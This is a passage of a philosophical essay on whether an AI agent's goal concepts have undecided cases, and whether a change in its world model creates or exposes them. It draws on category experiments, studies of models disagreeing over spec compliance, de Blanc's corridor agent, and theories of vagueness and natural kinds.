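McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave students lists of words under headings such as "fruit" and "fish". They collected ratings of how typical each item was, and also yes-or-no decisions about whether it belonged to the category. For each item they recorded how many people departed from the majority answer and how often the same person gave different answers on different occasions. Almost everyone agrees that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. With items of middling typicality, people disagreed with one another and also with their own earlier answers. (Rugs, paintings and televisions are awkward cases for "furniture".)

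Inconsistency within one person is better evidence of an undecided case than disagreement between people. If two people disagree about whether a rug is furniture, each may have a sharp concept of furniture that differs from the other's. But someone who says yes on one occasion and no on another, without learning anything new about rugs, probably has no settled rule.

But some of the inconsistency comes from people's unfamiliarity with the items rather than from the categories. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the same data and found that people were mostly more likely to say yes to more typical items, as we'd expect if they were judging similarity to a standard example. Some items departed from this pattern, partly because people weren't familiar with them. If you don't know what a lamprey is, you may hesitate over whether it's a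 fish, but that isn't evidence that the word "fish" has undecided cases.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for differences in people's concepts themselves. In their first experiment, 1,799 Americans judged either animals or politicians. Each participant got one target and 36 pairs of other items, and said which item in each pair was more like the target, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants saw every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

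Agreement between different people averaged only 50%, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The figure is hard to interpret because it can't be the simple rate at which pairs of people agree. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%, yet the reported range goes down to 33%.

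The main result comes from a separate analysis that grouped participants who answered similarly, allowing for individuals' inconsistency. It found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept in the sample and 9 to 19 for each politician. From these counts, the study estimated that the population has at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns. Participants were largely unaware of this variation and tended to expect about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anybody did.

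This is good evidence that people who use the same word often have different concepts in mind, but weaker evidence of undecided cases, because the experiment measured similarity, not membership. In a second experiment, participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. People who disagree about that could still pick out exactly the same animals as seals.

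### Models that read the same rules differently

AI companies now run something like these experiments on a larger scale. They write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that describe how their models should behave, and they often use other models to judge whether a response complies. These documents contain words much less clearly defined than "seal". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model to do by telling it to be "just".

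In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. They put the requests to twelve models from four companies and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models' answers diverged widely on more than 70,000 requests. This divergence doesn't tell us much about undecided cases, since different companies want different behaviour and all the requests were meant to be hard.

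In a smaller but more relevant part of the study, three models received the full text of OpenAI's model specification and judged whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of models agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. One model flagged 48% of the responses as problematic and another flagged 36%. Two models flagging responses at random at those rates would agree about half the time. The three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

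One of their disagreements has the same structure as the question about surrogate mothers. A parent asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 found no false statements in it and rated it compliant. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as violating the requirement of factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. An accurate account of science usually has no falsehoods and no glaring omissions. This curriculum had only the first feature, and the two judges based their verdicts on different features.

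In another case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. The judges disagreed, appealing to different principles, one about pushing back in the user's interest and one about transforming material that users supply. Both principles may clearly apply here. If so, the text lacks a rule for which takes priority, but no single concept is undecided.

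He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested rules one at a time, which excludes conflicts of that sort. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five open models judge real conversations against each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for two rules, one of which requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". If a user asks for a pasta recipe and gets one, judges could easily disagree about whether the response indicates such a desire. The rule assumes a situation in which that question makes sense, and most conversations aren't like that.

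The disagreement shrank when He and colleagues told all five models how to interpret a rule, for example to read it narrowly, although some instructions reduced it more than others. So part of the original disagreement came from differences in how the models interpreted rules by default.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had several models decide which of two responses better fitted a written principle. Where both models in a pair thought the principle applied, they picked the same response 73% of the time. But a single model run again on the same questions gave the same answer only 81% of the time. Without the second figure, we would have attributed a good deal of this inconsistency to differences between models.

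### From disagreement to indeterminacy

None of these numbers measures how many cases are undecided. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) propose a score that illustrates the difficulty. Each rater's judgment of a case is a number x, which is 1 for a firm yes, 0 for a firm no and 0.5 if the rater can't tell. The disagreement score for the case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average over all raters, and it runs from 0 to 1.

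Suppose five raters are sure a welded clip is a paperclip and five are sure it isn't. Then x̄ is 0.5 and the score is 1, the highest possible. The score is also 1 if all ten are torn. Dong and colleagues therefore split the score into a part due to individual indecision and a part due to differences between people. This distinguishes the two situations, but even both parts together don't show whether the case has an answer. If ten people look at a jar of coins and can't tell whether the number of coins is even, the score is 1 even though the number is either even or odd.

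We could let people count the coins in the jar. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for writing AI constitutions through public deliberation, has a similar safeguard. It classes a provision as contested only if people still disagree in good faith after informed discussion, so that more information wouldn't end the dispute. This test excludes disagreements like the one about the jar, but people could still disagree after informed discussion because some of them are mistaken.

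*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives an example of such mistakes. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, which sells AI security products, wrote long definitions of categories such as harassment and non-violent crime, and human annotators applied them to conversations. For non-violent crime, three annotators did not all agree on whether a conversation showed harmful intent in about 301 cases per 1,000, compared with 84 for three AI models given the same text. Berlin and Swanda examined the conversations on which most annotators differed from most models. They found that the annotators had filed conversations under neighbouring categories or reacted to alarming words instead of applying the written definitions, which already settled many of those cases.

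Agreement can mislead us too. When Berlin and Swanda replaced one-paragraph definitions with the long ones, disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. They achieved this by adding explicit rulings on cases such as abuse in fiction with no real target and hostility towards an AI. As with the factory's rule about the third bend, judges who follow these rulings will agree, but that doesn't show that the short definition already contained the answer.

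Disagreement is better evidence of an undecided case if the people who disagree know all the relevant facts, understand the word and haven't misapplied a rule. The welded paperclip nearly meets those conditions, since anyone can look at it and see what is wrong with it. Even then, two people who disagree about what to call it might have different concepts, each of which definitely includes or definitely excludes it. Or they might share a concept with a definite boundary that neither of them knows, in which case one of them is wrong.

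## Does a new ontology create undecided cases or expose old ones?

The welded paperclip is an undecided case even without new physics, so some gaps in a goal exist before any ontological shift. But a shift could add new gaps without changing the old ones, and the dissolution thesis could rest on the new ones alone.

On the exposure view, an ontological shift reveals indeterminacy that the goal concept already had; on the creation view, the shift produces it. Tegmark, who told the story about souls, argues against relying on fixed goals and writes that a new understanding of reality "reveals" the old goals to be undefined, which fits the exposure view. But he exempts goals stated in purely physical terms, which suggests that other goals start out well defined and later stop being so. He wasn't trying to settle this question, so his wording is weak evidence for either view.

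### Where a gap can come from

Let F be the agent's utility function on the states of the old ontology, O₀. F is total if it has a value for every state in O₀, and partial otherwise. Let φ be a translation that takes each state of the new ontology, O₁, to the corresponding state in O₀. The agent evaluates a new state x by computing F(φ(x)).

Suppose that F is total and that φ gives each new state exactly one old state. Then φ(x) always exists and F always has a value for it, so no new state is undecided, however strange the new ontology is. If some new state x is undecided after all, at least one of these things must have happened:

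- φ gives x an old state for which F has no value.
- φ gives x no old state.
- φ gives x several old states, and F doesn't have the same value for all of them.

A gap in F is indeterminacy that the goal already had, which fits the view that a new ontology exposes old undecided cases. A failure of φ looks more like indeterminacy that the new ontology created.

Many new states can correspond to one old state without creating undecided cases. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, sorts changes of ontology by how hard they are to handle. The easiest are those in which a "bridge law" connects a term of the old theory to a term of the new one, as with heat and the motion of molecules. Multiple realisability is harder. Pain, for example, may be one physical state in a human and a different one in a chimpanzee, so an agent with the goal of reducing pain might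 struggle to find all the physical states that count. But as long as each physical state corresponds to one old state, either pain or no pain, no case is left undecided.

### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc's toy agent shows what a translation looks like in practice. The agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it steps into the wall at either end, it stays where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

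The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly still stand at the right end. Less plausibly, it might stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it expected. Any other answer seems counterintuitive.

The method for finding φ looks for the translation that makes the two models behave as much alike as possible, without using these intuitions or the names of the states. It uses φ, which goes from the five-square model to the four-square model, and a second map that goes back. If we translate a state from the five-square model into the four-square model, predict there what a step to the right would do, and translate the result back, we should get something close to what the five-square model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations.

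Either map can divide a state among several others, with weights that add up to 1. De Blanc compares two predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If P is the true distribution and Q is the approximation, the divergence is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero if P and Q match and grows as Q gives less weight to outcomes that are likely under P.

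For example, the five-square model predicts with certainty that a step right from square 3 leads to square 4. Going through the four-square model instead, with the best maps the search found, gives square 4 a weight of only about 0.36. The divergence is therefore log(1/0.36), or about 1.02.

De Blanc added up the divergences for both actions and for the observations, in both directions, and searched for the maps with the smallest total. The search started from random maps and improved them by small changes. This technique, called hill-climbing, can stop before finding the best solution. It ended at several different solutions, and De Blanc published the best from ten runs.

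| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (weight 0.503) and 3 (weight 0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as intuition suggests, with a utility of 1 for the new right end and 0 for every other square. The middle square corresponds to two old squares, but neither was the right end, so it gets 0 either way.

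The last column shows a goal that de Blanc didn't consider, which is to stand in the second square. In the old ontology this goal is as definite as the other one: F is 1 for square 2 and 0 for squares 1, 3 and 4. But the new middle square gets 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 0 = 0.503, which is an average of a yes and a no. Whether the agent should treat the weights as probabilities is a separate question. F had a value for every old square, so the problem must come from φ, which maps the middle square to two old squares with different values.

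The agent couldn't do better by studying the corridor more closely. Flipping both corridors left to right swaps old squares 2 and 3 and leaves the new middle square in place. Any pair of maps has the same total divergence as its mirror image, so the method gives no grounds for favouring old square 2 over old square 3. The small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 probably reflects only where the search stopped.

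This matters more if we reverse the example. Suppose the agent believes there are five squares, wants to stand in the middle one, and discovers that there are only four. The published return map gives square 2 a value of 0.270 and square 3 a value of 0.283. An agent that maximised this value would always go to square 3, but only because of how the search happened to turn out.

### What the old goal covered

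A defender of the creation view can point out that, before the shift, the agent had a value for every state it could represent. No square was borderline, and nothing corresponded to the welded clip. After the shift, there is a square that may or may not satisfy the goal. Only the ontology changed, so the new ontology must have created the undecided case.

A defender of the exposure view can reply that F assigned values only to the squares of a four-square corridor. In that corridor, the second square from the left was also the third from the right, so nobody had to say which description mattered. In the new five-square corridor, the second square from the left is square 2 and the third from the right is square 3. As with "mother", two features had always gone together, and the goal didn't include a rule for cases where they separated.

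(The words "second square" do suggest counting from the left. But the agent has only a list of numbers attached to states, and the method ignores what anyone calls those states. If the designers had stored the description as well as the numbers, the goal would have been more determinate.)

De Blanc ends with a suggestion that makes the disagreement easier to see. We could give an agent a single model instead of two and assign utilities to only some of its states, leaving the agent to generalise to the rest. For the corridor, the combined model would have nine states, four for the squares of the short corridor and five for those of the long one. F would have values only for the first four. Learning that the corridor is long would just move the agent's probability from states that have utilities to states that don't.

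Both views are consistent with this description, since the same four numbers are a complete list for four states and an incomplete list for nine. They differ on which states the goal was supposed to cover. If a concept's domain is the set of states the agent can represent, F was total and the shift created the gap. If its domain is all possible cases, F was partial from the start and the shift exposed the gap. Similarly, a post office's price list that stops at two kilograms has nothing missing while the post office refuses heavier parcels, but it has never included a price for three kilograms.

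Imocrante and Zanetti (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Why Open Texture?* between "porosity", undecided cases within a concept's intended domain, and "openness", undecided cases outside its standard domain. We deal with porosity by sharpening the concept and with openness by expanding it, as mathematicians expanded "number". The welded clip is a case of porosity, and the middle square is a case of openness. They think Waismann meant openness by "open texture". If so, a goal can have open texture even though it has a definite value for every state in its standard domain. That helps the exposure view, but a defender of the creation view could accept it and still say the goal was determinate everywhere it was meant to apply.

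If the domain of F is everything the agent can represent, it is very large for a capable agent. De Blanc expects that, in practice, an agent would spread its belief over many ontologies, and Pärnpuu describes AIXI as considering every computable hypothesis about its inputs. An agent with that range of hypotheses and a goal about the world could represent a five-square corridor long before it had evidence of one. If its designers had assigned values only to four-square corridors, F was already partial, even by the creation view's standard. The creation view therefore best fits agents that can represent little beyond their current theory, but the dissolution thesis is mainly about agents that can represent a great deal.

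De Blanc suggests translating the goal into all the other ontologies before anyone turns the agent on, so that it starts with a complete utility function. A later change of ontology would then neither create nor expose undecided cases. But the value of the middle square would still come from the translation rather than the original goal.

If the domain is instead all possible cases, almost every concept is always indeterminate. The exposure view is then true of nearly any goal, but we learn very little from it about this one. Rivat, in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, suggests a standard in between, although for physics rather than goals. Rivat would select a theory's terms by asking whether we can specify what they refer to under the conditions where the theory is accurate. If we applied this standard to goals, an agent that uses classical physics would have a determinate goal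 when it heats an ordinary room, because classical physics predicts the behaviour of warm air well. Its goal would not extend to conditions in which classical physics fails. By this standard, the middle square probably lies outside the old domain, because the four-square model predicts correctly next to either end but goes wrong when the agent walks across the middle.

### The world before the shift

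An ontological shift changes the agent's model of the world without changing the world itself. The corridor already had five squares when the agent believed it had four, so the agent could have stood in the middle square before it knew the corridor had one.

Suppose the agent started at the left end and took two steps to the right. It would have believed it was in old square 3, where its utility is 0. If it had started at the right end and taken two steps to the left, it would have believed it was in old square 2, where its utility is 1. Both routes end in the same middle square, so whether the agent believed it had achieved its goal depended on which end it had started from. The goal therefore already gave inconsistent results for that square.

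Even after the agent learns the true layout of the corridor, it can't determine which of its old squares it was really in, because neither answer is better than the other. A defender of the creation view could say that the agent was simply wrong about where it was, just as someone can mistake salt for sugar without having an indeterminate concept of sugar. But tasting the salt would correct that mistake, whereas learning the layout doesn't settle which square the agent was in.

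David Papineau's *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) describes something similar in science. On his account, a theoretical term refers to whatever uniquely fits the assumptions that define it. "Atom", for instance, might refer to the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, which differ in kind from element to element and combine in simple whole-number ratios. Some assumptions about atoms clearly belong to the definition and some clearly don't, but for others, such as the assumption that atoms have nuclei, it may be indeterminate whether they belong.

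Papineau argues that this usually does no harm. The things that fit the core definition of "atom" all have nuclei, so the word refers to the same things whether or not we include nuclei in the definition. A loose definition causes trouble only if different ways of tightening it would change what the term refers to. That can happen in two ways:

- **Nothing fits all the assumptions.** People took a straight line to be the shortest path between two points and also assumed that it obeyed Euclid's geometry. In physical space, the shortest paths turned out not to be Euclidean. We can say that there are no straight lines in physical space, or that there are and they aren't Euclidean.
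- **More than one thing fits the core.** Newton's definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter fits two quantities in relativity theory, rest mass and relativistic mass.

In such cases, Papineau writes, a discovery "makes it manifest" that the looseness was not benign. This is close to the exposure view. Nature was already relativistic when Newton wrote about mass, so if the word fails to single out one quantity now, it failed to do so then. In a Newtonian world, though, the same loose definition would have picked out a single quantity. The indeterminacy therefore depends on both a loose definition and a world that doesn't fit it, and a new ontology only reveals the mismatch.

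Papineau also rejects the idea that changing a theory must change what its terms mean. A chemist who stops believing in phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, still has to use the word in its old sense to deny that phlogiston exists. So we can't defend the creation view simply by saying that new theories give old words new meanings.

This argument assumes that a goal, like Newton's word "mass", is about something in the world. If the agent's goal is only a function on the states of its own model, then facts that the model leaves out don't affect whether the goal is determinate. De Blanc's formalism treats goals this way. But de Blanc also wants agents that care about changes in the environment and not about a proxy for them, and for such agents the facts outside the model matter.

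### What the agent could already describe

The balance between the two views also depends on whether the agent could have described the undecided case before the shift.

The old ontology could already describe the welded clip, and F had no value for that state. A better theory of metals might describe the weld atom by atom, but that description would translate back into the same old state, so the exposure view is clearly right about cases like this.

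In other cases, the agent could have described the situation, but its theory ruled it out. A Newtonian could have imagined a ball that becomes harder to accelerate as it speeds up, but would have said no such ball exists. Suppose a Newtonian AI has the goal of increasing the mass of a one-kilogram ball, and it accelerates the ball to 60% of the speed of light. The ball's rest mass is still 1 kilogram, but its relativistic mass is now 1.25 kilograms, so whether the AI has achieved its goal depends on which mass counts. At 300 metres per second, the two masses differ by about half a trillionth of a kilogram, so nobody in Newton's time needed to choose between them.

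Shapiro and Roberts's description of failed presuppositions fits both views. They say that open texture "can become evident" when a presupposition fails, and a few sentences later that it "results" when we imagine the failure or it really happens. The exposure view seems better here, because the agent could represent the case but had no settled answer to it. A defender of the creation view could avoid this conclusion only by limiting the domain to states that the agent's theory allows. A goal could then be complete merely because the agent had a false belief about what could happen.

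A concept may also have covered several different attributes long before the agent's world model changed. De Benedetto explains the philosopher Mark Wilson's view that scientific theories are like atlases, made up of local maps with only partial connections between them. On this view, a word can refer to different physical attributes on different maps, and Wilson's main example is "hardness". If an AI had the goal of making the hardest possible material, it might find several translations of "hard" in a more fundamental physics and no reason to choose one. The ambiguity would be older than the AI's new physics, because people already used the word for more than one attribute.

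The creation view does best with cases the agent could not have described before its ontology changed. Take the goal of making diamond, as Arbital defines it, and suppose the designers remove the vagueness of "bonded" by ruling that two carbon atoms are bonded if they are less than 0.2 nanometres apart. In classical physics, every pair of atoms is always a definite distance apart, so the rule decides every case. In quantum physics, a pair may have no definite distance, only, say, a 70% chance of being found within 0.2 nanometres if measured. The rule doesn't settle whether such a pair is bonded, and nobody with a classical ontology could have stated the question.

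Imocrante and Zanetti consider whether quantum physics might explain open texture in general, an idea they trace to Waismann. They find the explanation unsatisfactory because it depends on contested claims about the nature of reality and applies only to concepts whose objects need a quantum description. But the number of bonded carbon atoms is one of those concepts. The rule never covered atoms without a definite distance, as a defender of the exposure view can point out, but it would be odd to call this a defect that the old goal already had, because no one could have noticed or fixed it.

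Even here, we may have no choice about much of the translation. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, argues that bridge laws can follow from a new theory together with the definitions of the old terms, so scientists don't always have to add them as separate assumptions. Suppose we define temperature partly by what it does, such as its effect on thermometers. If a quantum theory implies that a certain quantity has those effects, then that quantity is temperature. An ontology with no atoms among its fundamental objects could therefore still determine how warm a room is.

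The same goes for most of a diamond. Deep inside a crystal at room temperature, each carbon atom's position is spread over less than a hundredth of a nanometre, too little to make much difference to whether its neighbours are within 0.2 nanometres. The atoms count as bonded whether we use the average distance, the most likely distance or the chance of finding them close together. These rules disagree only about atoms partway to breaking free. Pärnpuu expects moving to a quantum model to take more than describing the same things in finer detail. This may make the translation hard to find, but it doesn't mean the translation will leave many cases undecided.

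Papineau gives a reason to be less confident that the new theory settles everything. Scientists once thought electricity and caloric were fluids that flowed between bodies. When they found that neither was a fluid, they kept saying that electricity exists but stopped saying that caloric does. Papineau doubts that anything made this the right way to use the two words. He suspects it depended on whether the scientists responsible wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it. If he is right, "caloric" wasn't clearly an empty concept when the fluid theory failed, but became one because of how scientists chose to speak.

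### Shifts that remove doubt

A new ontology can also settle previously undecided cases, but composing F with φ alone can't do this. If F has no value for an old state, then F(φ(x)) has no value for any new state x that φ maps to it.

A gap can disappear when the new ontology no longer includes the undecided case. An agent with a crude understanding of biology might wonder whether Waismann's gigantic cat would count as a cat. If it then learns that no animal with a cat's proportions could support its own weight at that size, no state in its new ontology will correspond to the case.

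A new ontology can also supply a distinction that settles an undecided case. Waismann's gold-like substance with a new sort of radiation may be an example. Shapiro and Roberts note that people now commonly define gold by its atomic number instead of its spectrum. To classify the substance, we would count the protons in its nuclei, and if there were 79 it would be gold. Gold-198 is radioactive, with a half-life of about 2.7 days, but it has 79 protons and nobody hesitates to call it gold. An agent that had been unsure whether to collect such a substance would now have an answer.

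Here the new ontology splits one undecided old state into two, one with 79 protons and one with some other number, and decides both. To get this result, the agent can't just look up its old values; it has to use "gold" as people do, for whatever underlying feature the clear samples share. Something similar can happen without new physics. Imocrante and Zanetti give an example of sharpening in which mathematicians replaced the informal notion of computability with the precise notion of a recursive function.

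The two views also disagree about cases that a new ontology settles. Atomic theory may have supplied an answer about radioactive gold where there had been none, or "gold" may always have applied to whatever shared the nature of ordinary samples, so that atomic theory revealed an existing answer. Shapiro and Roberts describe something close to the second option as the received view of natural kind terms, though they don't endorse it.

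If atomic theory revealed what "gold" already covered, it would be strange to say that relativity created the gap in "mass". In both cases the world stayed the same and people learned to describe it better. A defender of the creation view could consistently say that atomic theory also created the answer about gold, but then, before anyone knew about protons, nothing would have settled whether a lump of gold-198 was gold. That is hard to believe, so the comparison favours the exposure view for words like "gold" and "mass". It supports that view less strongly for "paperclip", because paperclips have no hidden nature that could settle what to call the welded clip.

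## Are these cases really undecided, or is the answer only unknown?

The exposure view and the creation view agree that some cases are undecided and disagree only about when they became so. Several philosophers would reject both views because they think concepts like "gold" had definite boundaries all along, and that people who hesitate over a strange case just don't know where the boundary is.

Those who say the answer is only unknown have a point about the evidence, since people can hesitate over a question that has an answer, such as how many coins are in a jar. In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Wright (1995) treats semantic indeterminacy, the idea that a word's meaning leaves some cases open, as a theory rather than a fact that a theory has to explain.

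### Sharp boundaries that nobody can find

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't locate. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, set it out in a 1994 book. He holds that we can account for vagueness without giving up classical logic or bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

Suppose we line up 541 wires. Wire 0 is straight, wire 540 is a finished paperclip with three bends of 180 degrees, and each wire has one degree more bend than the one before. If no wire were the first paperclip, then wire 1 wouldn't be a paperclip, because wire 0 isn't one. Neither would wire 2, and so on up to wire 540, which clearly is one. So there must be a first paperclip, with only one degree more bend than a wire that isn't a paperclip. Most theories of vagueness change the logic or the account of truth to avoid or soften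 this result. Epistemicists accept it and add that we can't find out which wire is the first paperclip.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), Williamson thinks the boundary between the wires that are paperclips and those that aren't depends on speakers' dispositions to use the word. *Vagueness*, a survey article for the *Routledge Companion to Philosophy of Language*, explains why he thinks we can't know where it is. A belief that is true only by luck isn't knowledge. Suppose English speakers' habits put the first paperclip at wire 412, but would have put it at wire 415 if a few speakers had been slightly stricter. Someone who believes wire 413 is a paperclip is right, but they would have believed the same thing if the boundary had been at 415, and then they would have been wrong. Wire 540 is far enough past the boundary to avoid this problem. Measuring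 wire 413 more carefully wouldn't help, because we would learn how far the wire is bent, not where the word's boundary lies.

This explains why our ignorance persists, but not why a sharp boundary seems incredible. The *Vagueness* survey points out that we can't know in advance which ticket will win a lottery either, yet we readily accept that one will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry. We don't know the rule that turns patterns of use into boundaries, and we probably couldn't recognise it if we found it, because we would have to check its results against boundaries we can't know.

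We can also keep the laws of classical logic without any of this. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every sharpening. Each sharpening of "paperclip" makes some wire the first paperclip, so it's true that there is one. But the sharpenings disagree about which wire it is, so we can't truly say of any particular wire that it is the first. Supervaluationists therefore give up bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, since "wire 412 is a paperclip" may be neither.

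The welded clip is harder for epistemicists than the half-bent wire. They have to say that it either is or isn't a paperclip, but it doesn't lie near a boundary on any scale, and our use of the word seems to support both answers about equally. Williamson's rule for ties is that a word doesn't apply unless use favours applying it. By this rule the welded clip isn't a paperclip, which seems tolerable. But suppose that the use of "mother" in 1900 gave equal support to the woman who supplies the egg and the woman who gives birth. Then the rule implies that the child has no mother. It's hard to believe that people in 1900 had already committed themselves to that.

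The rule doesn't help with names either. If mathematicians swapped i and −i, the two square roots of −1, throughout their work, every theorem would still be true. So nothing in their use of "i" determines which root it names, and if we said it names neither, it would name nothing.

### Boundaries that nature supplies

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended a more limited position about natural kinds, such as chemical elements and biological species, whose members share an underlying nature. Roughly, speakers introduce the word "gold" by picking out some samples and using the word for that kind of thing. The word then applies to whatever has the same inner constitution as the samples (or nearly all of them, since Kripke allows that a few may be fool's gold), even if nobody yet knows what that constitution is. On this view, when chemists found that gold is the element with atomic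 number 79, they discovered where the boundary had always been. The view is called externalism about natural kinds because it holds that the meaning of the word depends partly on facts outside speakers' heads.

The best argument for externalism is that it explains how science can progress. If "gold" got its meaning from people's theories, an alchemist and a modern chemist would be talking about different things, and we couldn't say that the chemist knows more about gold than the alchemist. LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, describes this as externalism's supposed major achievement, but disputes it. An agent with a goal about gold could apparently keep that goal however often its theory changed, because the samples would stay the same.

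But every sample belongs to several kinds at once. Henry Fairfield Osborn named *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905 from a fossil of something that was also a dinosaur, an animal and a big thing. This raises what philosophers call the qua problem, the question of what makes the name apply to one of these kinds rather than another. LaPorte thinks a little description solves it here. Osborn said he was naming the fossil's species, and neither dinosaurs nor animals form a single species.

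David Lewis gave a more general answer in the 1980s. Every piece of gold that anyone has examined is also "gold examined before the year 3000 or silver not examined before then". Our use of the word "gold" so far fits that strange property as well as it fits gold, but no one would say we mean the strange one. Lewis explains this by saying that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that have them really resemble one another, and that a more natural property is more eligible to be what a word means. On his view, a word means whatever best combines naturalness with fit to how we use the word.

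This excludes the silly candidates but may leave several sensible ones. *Vague So Untrue* argues that use, causal connections and naturalness together still don't single out one property for "red" to express.

### Diamonds, humans and paperclips

Externalism works fairly well for "diamond". If the word means whatever has the same crystal structure as jewellers' stones, it includes slightly impure stones, as we would expect, and excludes neopentane, the gas that Arbital's definition partly counted as diamond.

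Some meteorites contain lonsdaleite, a form of carbon that mineralogists also call hexagonal diamond. Each atom bonds to four others, as in a gemstone diamond, but the layers stack in a hexagonal pattern instead of a cubic one. Jewellers' stones, our samples of diamond, have both the four-way bonding and the cubic stacking, and both are natural properties, so neither the samples nor naturalness clearly settles whether lonsdaleite is diamond.

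The theory could help with "human" when the word means a member of our biological species. If species have natures of the right kind, biologists might find out whether Neanderthals belonged to ours. The patient on the ventilator clearly belongs to our species, but no fact about the species can settle whether the body is still a living person. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the point when a fertilised egg becomes a person as an example of an absolute borderline case, which no method of inquiry could settle.

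Natural kinds hardly help settle what "paperclip" means, because some paperclips are steel, some are plastic, and they share no interesting inner constitution. Schloeder explains in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* that, for externalists, an attempt to name a kind fails if the samples share no inner constitution, and the word then refers to nothing. Since paperclips obviously exist, "paperclip" must get its meaning in some other way. Favoring the more natural category could even give the wrong meaning. "Piece of steel" is a far more natural category than "paperclip", but an AI that made steel girders wouldn't be making paperclips.

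### The aeroplane on the island

In *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), Mark Wilson described islanders who see an aeroplane for the first time. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, retells the story about an isolated people he calls the Druids. On their island, all birds fly and nothing else does. The Druids have a word, "ave", and they believe that all aves are living things and that only aves can fly. Nothing they have said favours "bird" over "flying thing" as a translation.

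Suppose Edwin, a Druid, first sees an aeroplane in the air. He calls it an ave without hesitating, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first seen it on the ground, he would have said it wasn't an ave, and when it took off he would have concluded that some things that aren't aves can fly. In either case, he would believe he was using the word as he always had.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on speakers' sense of what they meant all along. Edwin would be equally confident in both cases, although the two verdicts contradict each other, so his confidence is no evidence that the old use settled which verdict was right. An epistemicist can still insist that "ave" had a definite meaning and that Edwin is wrong in one of the two cases, but nothing anyone could look up would show which one. An externalist might say that "ave" meant bird, because birds are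 a natural kind and flying things are not. That works only if the Druids were trying to name a natural kind, and the story gives no reason to think they were.

Jackman concludes that later use helps determine what people meant earlier. On his view, if the Druids end up calling aeroplanes "aves", then "ave" always meant flying thing. His real example is "Grant's zebra", a name that naturalists introduced around 1820 for a zebra in Kenya. They later gave a different name to a zebra from what is now Zimbabwe, and only afterwards found that the two types interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. An 1820 statement that Grant's zebra has striped feet was true as things turned out, but it would then have been false, because the southern animals don't have striped feet.

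Jackman acknowledges that many people resist the idea that what someone meant in 1820 could depend on what other naturalists did in 1823. He replies that we already let past use and other people's use affect what a speaker means, so it would be arbitrary to leave out future use. This removes the latent indeterminacy only if the future was already fixed in 1820. Otherwise, the meaning wasn't settled at the time, even though we can now correctly say what it was. Either way, Jackman's view doesn't help an agent that has to decide today whether to make welded clips, because if its own decision will determine what its goal always was, it can't consult the goal to decide.

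One could also deny that the old concept had a gap. *Open Texture of Concepts* (2018) treats Waismann's giant cat and radioactive gold as cases in which we replace one concept with a closely related one that has the same name. The old concept could then have been sharp, and the new one would cover the strange case. But this requires a fact about which sharp concept we had before, and the Druids' use of "ave" doesn't provide one.

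### Scientists who choose

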